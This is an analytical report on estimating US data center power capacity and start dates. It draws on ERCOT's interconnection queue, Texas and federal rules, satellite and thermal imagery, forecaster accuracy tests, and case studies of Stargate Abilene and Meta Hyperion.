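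ERCOT keeps a list of individual projects, but it sends the status reports to transmission companies. *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (Billo, 2026), a presentation to ERCOT's board, shows a sample with project numbers, owners and megawatts. The owners have names like "Big Data" and "ABC", so they are presumably placeholders. A program that scraped the slide could mistakenly add its 18 sample projects to a database of real ones.

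### Why queues overstate what will be built

A developer that wants one campus may request power in several places and build wherever it can connect first. Every request adds to the queue's total. Texas now makes developers disclose similar requests elsewhere, but the published totals don't show how many are duplicates.

Developers and landowners also have good reason to apply for a grid connection before they have a customer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that getting one takes 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas, and that companies now sell or lease land that already has a connection.

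Applying for a grid connection costs far less than building a data center. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, including the chips. A $100,000 study fee for a one-gigawatt request is 1/300,000 of that amount.

Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than 1,000 GW in US load queues as of June 2026, about twice as much as six months earlier, and consider most of it highly speculative. Epoch AI largely avoids counting speculative projects by including planned sites only if construction has started and they have a significant chance of completion.

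### The Texas queue and Senate Bill 6

| Date | Requests (GW) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 | Latitude Media |
| November 2025 | 226 | Latitude Media |
| March 26, 2026 | 410 | Billo |
| Late May 2026 | 438 | New Project Media |
| June 2026 | 474 | Vegas |

Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that data centers made up 87.6% of the queue in March. The queue was then nearly five times the highest demand ever recorded on the ERCOT grid, 85.5 GW. EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) gives a new peak of 91.1 GW on July 22, but the queue had grown too. According to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*, senior grid officials cautioned that the headline number means far less than it seems to.

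Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, partly to filter out weak projects. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, its main conditions are proof of site control, a study fee of at least $100,000, and mandatory curtailment terms, which require large users to cut their demand in certain circumstances. They write that speculative filings began to slow after the law introduced these conditions.

The totals don't show this. The queue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and June 2026. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) attributes a slight dip in February and early March to cancellations, but developers filed 198 new requests in the first quarter. Some may have been hurrying to apply before the batch process began. The totals alone can't show whether filings would have grown even faster without the law.

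The law also took time to implement. An April *ERCOT Update* for state senators (Vegas, 2026) summarized connection standards that the utility commission had only proposed in March. The standards included financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, most of it nonrefundable. A one-gigawatt project would have to post $50 million, 500 times the minimum study fee, which should deter many more speculators.

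### How Batch Zero shortened the list

The entry rules for Batch Zero had a much clearer effect than the law's first year. Vegas (2026), in the July *ERCOT Update*, sorted the requests by whether they qualified:

| Result on July 28, 2026 | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, with capacity preserved from earlier studies | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, treatment still undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible, but ERCOT has yet to allocate capacity | 127 | 114 |
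| Excluded, no computer model submitted | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

The rules cut the list by 59%, from about 498 GW to 204 GW. The excluded projects may still go ahead, because their developers can apply for the next batch from summer 2027. But analysts can now separate them from projects that have completed at least some technical work.

Even the eligible projects add up to more than twice the record peak, and many of their applications needed more work. Developers had to submit models of how their sites would behave during grid disturbances. ERCOT (2026) reports that only about 18% of the first 290 models it reviewed were acceptable. Developers whose models fell short had 24 days to fix the problems.

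On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data center projects before any more could connect. Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, reports that the audit covers 250 to 300 projects in Batch Zero. ERCOT paused energization of data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. Seventeen sites due to connect by the end of 2026 had completed every other ERCOT step. Their combined peak is planned to reach 6,608 MW over five years. A satellite image of such a site could show finished halls and substation, but not that the site was still waiting for permission to draw grid power.

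The audit also shows that much of the earlier evidence was developers' own assurances. For many projects, developers could simply attest that they had ordered equipment, hired a contractor and found a customer. ERCOT can now ask for purchase orders, delivery schedules and contracts, and inspect certain sites that are due to connect before April 2027. Developers already had to document site control, but an option to buy the land was enough. An option holder can usually walk away, so site control is weaker evidence of commitment than the term suggests.

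ERCOT is due to file its findings on December 10, 2026. A second report will cover the projects' effects on communities, including sites as small as 25 MW. In April, 157 data centers and crypto mines between 25 and 75 MW were waiting to connect, totaling about 8,766 MW. The governor asked for details on ownership, expected power and water use, on-site generation and cooling, which would be very useful for mapping. But ERCOT plans to name unresponsive projects only in a confidential version, so the public version may not identify many sites.

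### Federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while states oversee most sales to electricity users. Large data centers affect both, and the boundary between federal and state authority is in dispute. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is largely outside FERC's authority, so the federal rules mostly don't apply in Texas, which has its own rules that don't apply elsewhere.

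FERC issued orders on June 18, 2026, to the six regional grid operators it regulates, following an advance notice of possible rules in October 2025. Each operator had 60 days to justify its rules for large users or propose new ones, according to Texas RE (2026), which oversees grid reliability in Texas. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the orders as less than the Trump administration had wanted. FERC's David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

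PJM, which runs the grid in a large region from Virginia to Illinois, wanted to be able to curtail large users that don't bring matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of its plan, finding that the curtailment scheme intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

The major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study large users and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. PJM's joint review could help outside researchers if PJM also published data center requests in as much detail as power plant requests, but a joint review doesn't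 guarantee this.

### Discounting a request by stage

To turn a queue into a forecast, an analyst can multiply the megawatts at each stage by the chance that they will be built. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the amounts from ERCOT's April 2026 report. The chances below are only illustrative:

| Stage | Requested (GW) | Assumed chance | Expected (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
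| No study submitted | 321 | 5% | 16 |
| Study under review | 93.7 | 20% | 19 |
| Agreements and security in place | 22 | 70% | 15 |
| Approved to energize, not yet running | 3.2 | 95% | 3 |
| Already running | 5.9 | 100% | 6 |
| **Total** | **445.8** | | **59** |

The forecast is about 13% of the headline total. It depends heavily on the chance assigned to the first row, which is also the hardest to judge. Raising that chance from 5% to 10% would add another 16 GW, more than the expected contribution from projects with agreements and security in place.

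Other methods give higher figures. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the 410 GW queue as "phantom" demand, leaving about 99 GW. Counting all demand eligible for Batch Zero would give 204 GW. ERCOT considered discounting data centers by a historical "realization rate", based on how many had connected as expected, but recommended relying on Batch Zero projects instead. Relying on Batch Zero makes sense for deciding which projects to study, but it would give a generous forecast of what developers will build.

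The 5.9 GW already running is 1.3% of the total requested, but this share is not a reliable success rate because most of the requests are less than two years old, and few sites of this size could have connected by now. Comparing the 5.9 GW with the 63 GW in the queue at the end of 2024 gives 9%. That is still crude, because some of those projects will connect later and some of the running sites may have joined the queue after 2024.

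Weighting requested capacity by the chance of completion works less well for a single site. Suppose a developer has requested 1,000 MW and its study is under review. If the project has a 20% chance of completion, the expected capacity is 200 MW, but the most likely outcome is that nothing gets built. A map should therefore show a 1,000 MW proposal with a low chance of completion, rather than a 200 MW data center. If the developer builds it, the 1,000 MW would be facility power, or about 714 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The site might also receive only part of its request, or take several years to reach the full amount.

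Evidence from outside the grid connection queue can raise or lower the estimated odds that a project will be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past the riskiest phase when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power, and approved permits. They also look for orders of equipment with long delivery times, because such orders require deposits.

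### What a contract or a new power plant adds

A signed contract is stronger evidence than a request, but "contracted" can mean several things. The utility company American Electric Power (AEP) reported that its AEP Texas subsidiary had 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, 88% of it for data centers and crypto mines. Yet in April, only about 31 GW across all of ERCOT had at least its agreements and security in place. If both figures are right, AEP Texas must be counting contracts with projects that had not met all of ERCOT's requirements. Data Center Frontier notes that AEP's conditions include site control, up-front construction funding and disclosure of overlapping requests. These conditions make the 41 GW more credible than ordinary requests, though AEP warns that connection dates depend on available resources.

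The most useful terms to look for are the minimum payments and the cost of cancelling. A customer has a strong reason to build if it must pay for most of its reserved power whether or not it uses it, but not if it can cancel and lose only a small deposit. Texas load forecasts should become more informative in this respect, because Vegas reports that after 2026 they will include only large loads with signed interconnection agreements that meet the new standards.

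A new power plant is often even better evidence if the utility is building it for a particular customer. The utility usually needs the state commission's approval, so the docket may contain the plant's size, cost and schedule, along with testimony about why the customer needs it. The evidence is especially strong if the customer is paying. For example, Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Meta will pay the full cost of building and operating a dedicated Entergy plant. In the calculation above, a commitment like that might justify raising the chance from 70% to 90%.

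A power plant's capacity can differ from that of the data center it is built to supply. The utility may build extra to cover breakdowns or serve other customers, and the data center may also draw on existing plants. A 1,000 MW plant is good evidence of a large data center, but the contracted demand is a better guide to the data center's capacity.

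## Judging when a site will start running

Once a developer has land, permits and a source of power, the start date depends mostly on construction, which outsiders can follow in satellite images. A site is operational when its chips have power and are in use, but companies use "operational" more loosely. Epoch AI notes that some count from the day a site first draws power and others from the day its computing clusters come online, so people can honestly give different dates for the same building.

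### From cleared land to a tidy parking lot

The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages in their usual order: site clearing, planning of the data hall, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning, which is the testing before handover. Recent projects give a rough idea of how much time is left at each stage:

| What is visible | Rough time left | Where the figure comes from |
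|---|---|---|
| Cleared land | 16 to 21 months | First building at Stargate Abilene; SynMax's median |
| Foundations | Up to 22 months for a large group of halls | New Carlisle |
| First steel | About 14 months | SynMax's median |
| Finished roof | 5 months or more | Epoch AI's default |
| All cooling and backup power | Up to 4 months | A building in Fayetteville, Georgia |
| Little construction equipment, many parked cars | Weeks, or already running | Abilene |

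The figure for foundations is high because it covers the time until the last of 16 halls was running. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* uses it to project that the next 14 halls, whose first foundations were visible in May 2026, will be running in March 2028. The substation has no fixed place in the sequence, but a building without a connection to a substation or power plant can't start, however complete it looks.

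SynMax, the monitoring company that flew a thermal drone over Fairwater, forecasts completion from the dates when land clearing begins and when the first structure goes up. SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* gives these dates for three data center buildings. The first structure went up between 31 and 181 days after clearing began, but SynMax's median forecast for all three is completion exactly 413 days after the first structure. SynMax apparently applies one historical figure once the first structure is up, without adjusting the median for the building's size or the builder's record, so its forecast is a useful benchmark but a crude estimate for any single site.

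Even a rough benchmark is enough to identify an impossible schedule. Another building on SynMax's list was due online on June 30, 2026, but workers only began clearing its land on March 13. SynMax's median forecast is December 2027.

Cleared land is also good evidence that a project is real. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports only one cancellation, a 150 MW solar farm, among 136 GW of projects that had cleared land. Those projects include power plants as well as data centers. SynMax's tracking goes back only to April 2025, so some of them may still fail.

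Small sites are harder to track. SynMax at first reported no land clearing at a 40 MW project near Glasgow because the plot was too small for its usual detection threshold. It later found that workers had cleared the land in January 2026 and put up the first structures in June.

### The 150-day rule

Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete. The delay allows time for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the date until there is evidence of both.

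Epoch AI estimated that the first seven buildings at New Carlisle were running by June 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. In October, the head of Amazon Web Services said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with seven buildings operating.

Later buildings took longer. Epoch AI counted Building 11 as operational only in December 2025, more than seven months after its roof was complete. It allowed nine months for Buildings 17 and 18, instead of the usual five, because the equipment around them was unfinished. At Abilene, a statement from Oracle implied that one building still wasn't running almost seven months after its roof was complete. At these large campuses, 150 days from roof completion to operation looks more like a minimum than an average.

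The rule is least useful when a site is waiting for power. Several of the tents at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had roofs by January 18, 2026, so the rule alone would have predicted a start by June 17. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* found that the tents looked finished in late August but were still waiting for a gas plant, and moved the expected start to November 30, 316 days after the January image.

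The roof date can be uncertain too, because a site may go weeks without a clear image. A roof that first appears complete in a January image may have been finished in December.

### Signs that a building is in use

A finished building can stand idle, and ordinary photographs give only a few clues about whether it is in use. One is vapor above the cooling towers, as at Council Bluffs, but dry coolers and air-cooled chillers produce none. Another is blur from spinning fan blades, which may show in a very detailed picture, usually one taken from a drone or aircraft. A short exposure can freeze a moving blade, though, so a fan that looks still in a photograph may be running, and video is better for checking.

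Cars are a weaker clue. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* treats neatly parked cars as a sign of a finished building and trucks and construction equipment as a sign of an unfinished one. In March 2026, two buildings at the Abilene site looked complete but had fewer cars beside them than the two already running, so Epoch AI suspected that they weren't yet fully in use. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious and treats vehicles only as a sign that staff are probably on site.

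Heat is better evidence because working chips always produce it. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* explains that a thermal camera can distinguish a building that only has power from one whose servers are working, because the coolers outside look warm when the servers are busy and cold when the building is idle or off. SynMax found the coolers at Abilene's first two buildings uniformly warm and called this definitive evidence of AI computing. That claim is too strong, because a thermal image can't show what the servers are doing. Builders also test cooling systems before handing over a building, so the first warmth may come from a test.

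A drone survey of Prometheus on August 31, 2026 was more convincing because its two readings agreed. Epoch AI used infrared video from the company RAAD to study six tents and the gas plant that supplies them. The roof vents were bright on four of the six tents (67%). At the plant, the turbines that were running had a combined rating of 138.8 MW out of 200 MW (69%). Neither figure measures power use, but together they are good evidence that four tents were in use and two were not.

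Thermal satellites could do some of this without a flight over each site. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images with 3.5-meter pixels and says they often reveal a start days or weeks before a public announcement. At that resolution, even a large fan covers only a few pixels, so the images suit whole banks of coolers better than single units. SatVu made these claims in January 2026, before it launched its second satellite on March 30, and gave no example of an AI data center whose start it had detected. Clouds also block thermal infrared light, although SatVu says the service works in any weather.

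### Nebius in New Jersey and Core Scientific in Denton

Chillers and heat gave very different start dates for the data center that Nebius is building in Vineland, New Jersey. In March 2025 its developer, DataOne, promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues tracked the chillers in satellite images. The first batch, enough for 25 MW, went onto the roof in September, and they concluded that DataOne had delivered it by about October. On December 15 workers were still installing the second batch. The researchers estimate that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months instead of the planned four. They still consider that very fast for the industry.

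On March 9, 2026, SynMax flew a thermal drone over the same building and found its rooftop coolers uniformly cold. SynMax's *The Weekly Vulcan Report (Clone)* (2026) dates the first clear sign of operation to June 25, when parts of the cooling banks were warm and 25 of the 62 generators in a nearby yard had hot exhaust stacks. SynMax estimates that the running generators were supplying 35 to 50 MW, but it also says that such units typically produce 1 to 1.5 MW each, which would give only 25 to 38 MW.

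Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that roughly 25 MW was energized in December. That could be true of the electrical equipment, but 25 MW of busy servers would have warmed at least some of the coolers. A single flight can't rule out a temporary shutdown in March. Still, the evidence supports June better than October as the start of actual use, so a map that treated installed chillers as working capacity would have dated the start about eight months too early.

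Missing chillers are more conclusive. Core Scientific was building data centers in Denton, Texas, and elsewhere for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. Core Scientific first planned to begin deliveries by mid-2025, then aimed to deliver 250 MW by the end of the year. It blamed the delays on permits and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 servers, and later on weather and construction problems. An image from October 29, 2025 showed several Denton buildings with no chillers. With two months left, Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that Core Scientific would miss the target, and warned their clients before CoreWeave's quarterly results.

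### SynMax's test of its own forecasts

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* compares the company's forecasts with what happened. It covers the 168 projects in SynMax's data as of September 8, 2025 that its partner IIR Energy, a market data company, expected to be online by June 30, 2026. These projects totaled 11 GW, of which 5.5 GW came online by that date.

SynMax had forecast an earliest, a median and a latest date for each project. It checked how often a project missed its reported date when that date was earlier than SynMax thought likely:

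| Reported date | Projects | Capacity (GW) | Share of capacity that was late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 | 99% |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 | 79% |
| Any time before its median date | 100 | 7.5 | 69% |

SynMax calls these percentages success rates, and it counts a success when its forecast implied that the reported date was too early and the project did miss that date. The rates don't measure how close SynMax's own dates were. If SynMax expected a project to open in August 2026 and it opened in 2028, that would still count as a success.

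Half of the capacity on the list was late, so predicting that every project would be late would have been right for 50% of it. The 69% is modestly better than that, and the 99% is far better, though it comes from only 12 projects. Subtraction also gives a useful result that SynMax doesn't mention. Projects with reported dates after its median totaled 3.5 GW, and about nine-tenths of that capacity arrived on time.

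Some of SynMax's figures are inconsistent. The last row should include the 51 projects in the first two rows, but it has 100, and SynMax doesn't explain the other 49. The text also gives accuracy at the median date as "near 50%", while the table gives 69%. The table's figure is more plausible, because a project due before the median date should have a better than even chance of being late.

SynMax sells these forecasts, designed the test itself and used only one starting date. An independent test using several starting dates would be more persuasive, especially if it compared predicted dates with actual ones.

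About 10 GW came online by June 2026, close to the 11 GW you would have forecast by adding up the projects in the database in September 2025. That forecast would have been close only because projects missing from the original list contributed 5.3 GW, which made up for the listed projects that were late.

### The 2026 dispute over delays

Widely reported estimates in early 2026 suggested that a large share of the data centers due that year would be late. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a finding by Sightline Climate, a data company, that up to half of the world's projects due that year could face delays. Sightline also found that as much as 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no signs of construction. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build. On April 1, Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW expected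 in the United States in 2026 was under construction.

The Financial Times followed on April 16 with an analysis of SynMax's data and reported that almost 40% of US projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* summarizes the analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) puts the expected delays at more than three months. One example was a 1.4 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. By early April, workers had cleared plots for six of its ten buildings and started building only one. SynMax thought a single building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic.

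OpenAI and Oracle replied that their projects were on schedule. They may have meant a schedule that outsiders hadn't seen, but the whole campus clearly would not be ready in 2026. Epoch AI expects it to be complete in late 2028.

Companies can also change a schedule and then meet the new one. Khazna announced in October 2024 that its Ajman site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later, it gave December 2026 as the date for an "initial project phase". SynMax now records both the original and current dates, which is sensible because a project that meets its current date may still be later than first planned.

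Knuhtsen and colleagues rejected the claim that half of the year's capacity was delayed or canceled. They argued that Sightline's list leans toward large, publicly announced projects by inexperienced developers, which are the most likely to be late. By their count, two of the biggest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, not counting anything built by landlords. SemiAnalysis had expected the speculative projects in 2028 or later, so their delays didn't affect its forecast for 2026. Over six months, that forecast changed by about 1% for sites the big cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for colocation.

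They are right that a project with no customer, permits or equipment was never going to add capacity in 2026, and that "delayed" shouldn't be taken to mean "canceled". But the small revisions to the forecast don't prove much, because a stable forecast can still be wrong. In SynMax's test, half the capacity on a professional list was late, so amateur trackers can't be the whole explanation. The two sides could both be right, since reported dates for individual projects are often wrong, but the industry's total can hold up because other projects arrive in their place. The claim of a 50% shortfall was still circulating in July, when Patrizio (2026) used it as the headline of *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*.

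Forecasters also disagree about how much new US capacity will come online in 2026. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* (2026) forecasts 14 to 16 GW, while SemiAnalysis and IIR Energy both forecast 21 GW. SynMax points out that land had not yet been cleared for about 2 GW of the 21, and that several more gigawatts would have to come online earlier than SynMax's median dates.

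The latest count, from SynMax's own test, is 10 GW and appears to cover September 2025 to June 2026. If the openings were evenly spread, about 6 GW of that came in the first half of 2026. Reaching SynMax's forecast range would then take another 8 to 10 GW in the second half, while reaching 21 GW would take about 15 GW, nearly two and a half times the earlier pace. SynMax's forecast therefore looks more likely, but 21 GW is still possible if most of the 10 GW opened in the spring.

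### Epoch AI's forecasts a year later

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power and when two others would open their first phases. These forecasts are easier to check than a national total because each is for a specific site and month. The comparison below converts the database's current IT power to facility power using Epoch AI's default ratios, 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene and 1.2 for the rest.

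| Site | Milestone | Forecast in November 2025 | Current entry | Later by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1 GW | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | 1 GW | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville | 1 GW (borderline) | March 2026 | 0.76 GW since June 2026, no growth projected | Not expected |
| Prometheus | 1 GW | May 2026 | July 2027 (projected) | 14 months |
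| Abilene | 1 GW | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimated) | 4 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | First phase | March 2026 | April 2026 | 1 month |
| Hyperion | First phase | January 2028 | December 2028 (projected) | 11 months |

None of the sites was early, and only three of the five expected to pass 1 GW in 2026 seem to have done so. The original forecast for Fayetteville overestimated the site's size as well as how quickly it would be built, since Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now lists 636 MW of IT power there and projects no increase. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

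Waiting for power plants accounts for much of the delay at the two most delayed sites. In *Meta Hyperion*, Epoch AI describes several buildings as complete or nearly complete in September 2026 but doesn't expect any of them to run until two gas plants open at the end of 2028. At Prometheus, some tents had to wait for a gas plant, and the site also needs three rented halls that Epoch AI expects to open one by one during 2027.

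The evidence behind the current dates varies. Microsoft announced the April date for Fairwater Wisconsin. w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports that in June the company declared the site fully operational and ahead of schedule, so a site can open later than an outsider forecast and still be ahead of its owner's plan. The June date for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which combines a company filing with separate estimates based on the cooling equipment and the turbines.

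The November date for Abilene is weaker. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI assumed they would take seven months, as an earlier building had from a similar stage. The March date for New Carlisle is also based on the pace of earlier buildings. In both cases the table compares one Epoch AI estimate with another, so the real delay could be longer or shorter than the table suggests.

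The median delay for the six sites with a new date is four months. Someone using Epoch AI's projections for similar campuses could reasonably add about that much, and considerably more if the site has to wait for its own power plant.

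## Three campuses reconstructed: Stargate Abilene, Meta Hyperion and Microsoft Fairwater

The most useful source differs from one campus to the next. At Stargate Abilene, company statements clarified most of what the images left unclear. At Hyperion, which Meta is building in Louisiana, utility filings are more useful than overhead images. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, images revealed a change of plan, but they don't fit well with the grid data or the company's schedule.

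### Abilene: the power of one building

Abilene has eight buildings of nearly the same design, so Epoch AI mainly needed to estimate the power capacity of one. It collected six estimates of facility power per building, some from reported capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and it chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. For the whole campus, the range is 1,112 to 1,520 MW, a difference nearly equal to the capacity of three buildings at 147 MW each.

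The chosen figure is near the bottom of the range, but there is a good reason to prefer it. Crusoe, which built the campus, reported 103 MW of IT power per building. Dividing the estimates by that figure gives the peak PUE each one implies:

139 / 103 ≈ 1.35

147 / 103 ≈ 1.43

190 / 103 ≈ 1.84

The first two ratios are close to Epoch AI's default of 1.4. A ratio of 1.84 would mean that cooling and losses use 84% as much power as the computing equipment, which is hard to believe for a new building.

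The substation capacity also supports the lower figures. The site has a 200 MW substation from 2022, which the owner expanded in 2024, and a newer 1 GW substation. Together they could supply 150 MW per building. This is a rough check, because the gas turbines on the site can add to the grid supply.

Crusoe also disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With the B200 figures used earlier, that gives:

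50,000 × 1,200 W × 1.74 ≈ 104 MW of IT power

50,000 × 2.53 ≈ 127,000 H100e

The first result is within about 1% of Crusoe's power figure. It also rules out the "superchip" misreading described earlier, under which a building would need about 209 MW of IT power. But the close match shows only that Crusoe's two numbers are consistent with each other.

### Abilene: building by building

The start dates are less certain than the capacity. Epoch AI bases them on a different mix of evidence for almost every pair of buildings:

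| Buildings | Estimated start | Total IT power (MW) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | 103 | Crusoe's announcement and an image |
| 2 | December 24, 2025 | 206 | Completion date in a state filing |
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | 412 | One month after a post by Oracle |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | 618 | Oracle's call with investors |
| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | 824 | Comparison with Building 3 |

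Crusoe announced on September 30, 2025, that the first phase of the campus, Buildings 1 and 2, was live, but it did not clearly say that both were fully running. An image from four days earlier showed neatly parked cars beside Building 1 and trucks and construction equipment still at Building 2, so Epoch AI counted only Building 1 in the first row. OpenAI had said that Oracle began delivering server racks in June, and Epoch AI considered three months long enough to install 50,000 chips.

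Epoch AI also wrote that the 200 MW substation was enough for both buildings, but at 147 MW each, they would need 294 MW. Either the 200 MW figure leaves out the 2024 expansion, or the second building relied partly on the gas turbines. Five turbines were in place that September, and five more were under construction.

The date for Building 2 comes from a Texas construction filing, which listed it as the expected completion date for four data halls and some offices. In an image from January 15, Building 2 looked as finished as Building 1, so the date can't be far wrong.

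### Abilene: the April 2026 correction

By March 24, 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, and the date given for Building 4 in a filing had passed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, estimated that four of the eight buildings were running, with about 0.6 GW of facility power and half a million H100 equivalents.

Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was already operational in Abilene. That is almost exactly the IT power of two buildings, and if Oracle meant facility power, it is less than two buildings need. Either way, four buildings could not have been running, so the April 17 estimate was about twice the true figure.

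Epoch AI moved the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23. The new date is also an estimate, since no image or statement shows that they started then. It allows one more month after Oracle's post, which gives the buildings roughly the same 16 months from land clearing that Building 1 took.

Oracle gave much firmer figures on September 10, when executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, representing 618 MW and 75% of the total. This works out to 103 MW per building and 824 MW for the campus, the same as Crusoe's figure. Because Oracle owns the chips rather than the buildings, Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use. Buildings 5 and 6 had roofs in late July, but workers were apparently still fitting them out, so they could have started running at any time in the six weeks before Oracle's statement.

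The November date for the last two buildings assumes that they needed seven months from March 2026, the time Building 3 was thought to have taken from a similar stage in September 2025. But that estimate used an April start date for Building 3, which Epoch AI has since revised to May 23. Building 3 therefore needed eight months, and by the same reasoning the last two buildings would start in late November. Of the 824 MW that Epoch AI lists as running, Oracle has confirmed 618 MW, and the other 206 MW is inferred from a comparison of two photographs.

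Identifying the campus boundary also requires documents. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. In satellite images, that site could easily look like part of Stargate. Including it would overstate the 1.2 GW that OpenAI uses or will use there by about three-quarters.

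### Hyperion: finished buildings without a start date

Workers began clearing land for Hyperion in December 2024. By April 19, 2026, the first two of nine buildings had finished roofs and much of their cooling equipment. The 150-day rule would have put their start of operations in mid-September. An image from September 19 showed three complete buildings with nearly finished cooling, and work on most of the others was well advanced.

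Epoch AI nevertheless expects none of them to run until two gas plants open at the end of 2028, more than two years after the rule's date. The utility Entergy Louisiana is building three plants to serve the campus and needed permission from the state's Public Service Commission, which put the project's dates in a public case file. Kunkel (2025), an energy consultant who testified for two groups critical of the plan, cites Entergy's schedule, which lists two plants beside the campus for December 2028 and a third, at Entergy's Waterford site, for December 2029. The commission approved the plan in August 2025. Entergy has since broken ground on the first two plants, known as Franklin Farms, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state-of-the-art generation facilities*.

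Epoch AI is right to give this schedule more weight than the images, but its assumption that nothing will run before the plants open is weaker.

Hyperion is a grid customer, unlike a site that depends entirely on its own turbines. Epoch AI describes the third plant, Waterford, as nearby, but it is in Killona, near New Orleans, at the other end of the state. If Meta can use power from there, it can in principle use power from Entergy's existing plants too. Kunkel notes that Entergy expected to buy electricity on the market to help serve the site. In *Direct Testimony of Devi Glick* (2025), prepared for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, Glick found that Meta's demand exceeded the combined capacity of all three plants, so Entergy would have to cover the gap with existing plants, purchases or new construction. Glick also cites a plan for Meta to take construction power in 2025 and ramp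 up to full capacity by 2029.

On the other hand, Glick points out that Entergy had projected a shortage of generating capacity from 2026 even without the data center, so it has little to spare for a large early start. The end of 2028 is a sensible date for the first gigawatt, but a few hundred megawatts could plausibly run earlier. We can't tell from the public versions of the testimony, because Meta's load figures are blacked out.

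The projected cost of the approved power project rose from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May, according to *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks* (Arbaje, 2026). In November, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that one of the plants was over its original budget. Higher costs don't necessarily mean a later opening, and Epoch AI kept the 2028 date when it updated its entry on November 27. A thermal drone flight like the one at Prometheus would be a better test of whether anything is running early.

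### Hyperion: 2,064 MW or 5 GW

Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW a year later. The first two plants could supply the 2028 load, since their 1,508 MW is 1.35 times the IT power. The third plant would add 754 MW of generation, less than the 947 MW of IT power added in 2029. Together, the three plants have 2,262 MW, only 1.10 times the final IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes that companies like Meta need 1.2 times their IT power, so the campus would need about 2,480 MW, around 215 MW more than the plants can produce. Glick also found a shortfall, and the gap is another reason not to treat the plants as the site's only supply.

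Other trackers also give some support to the total of about 2 GW. Industrial Info's *Louisiana greenlights massive power projects for Meta data center* describes the original campus as nine buildings and 2 GW, and Cleanview lists 2,000 MW for the first phase, with operation in 2029. They may all be repeating the same company figure.

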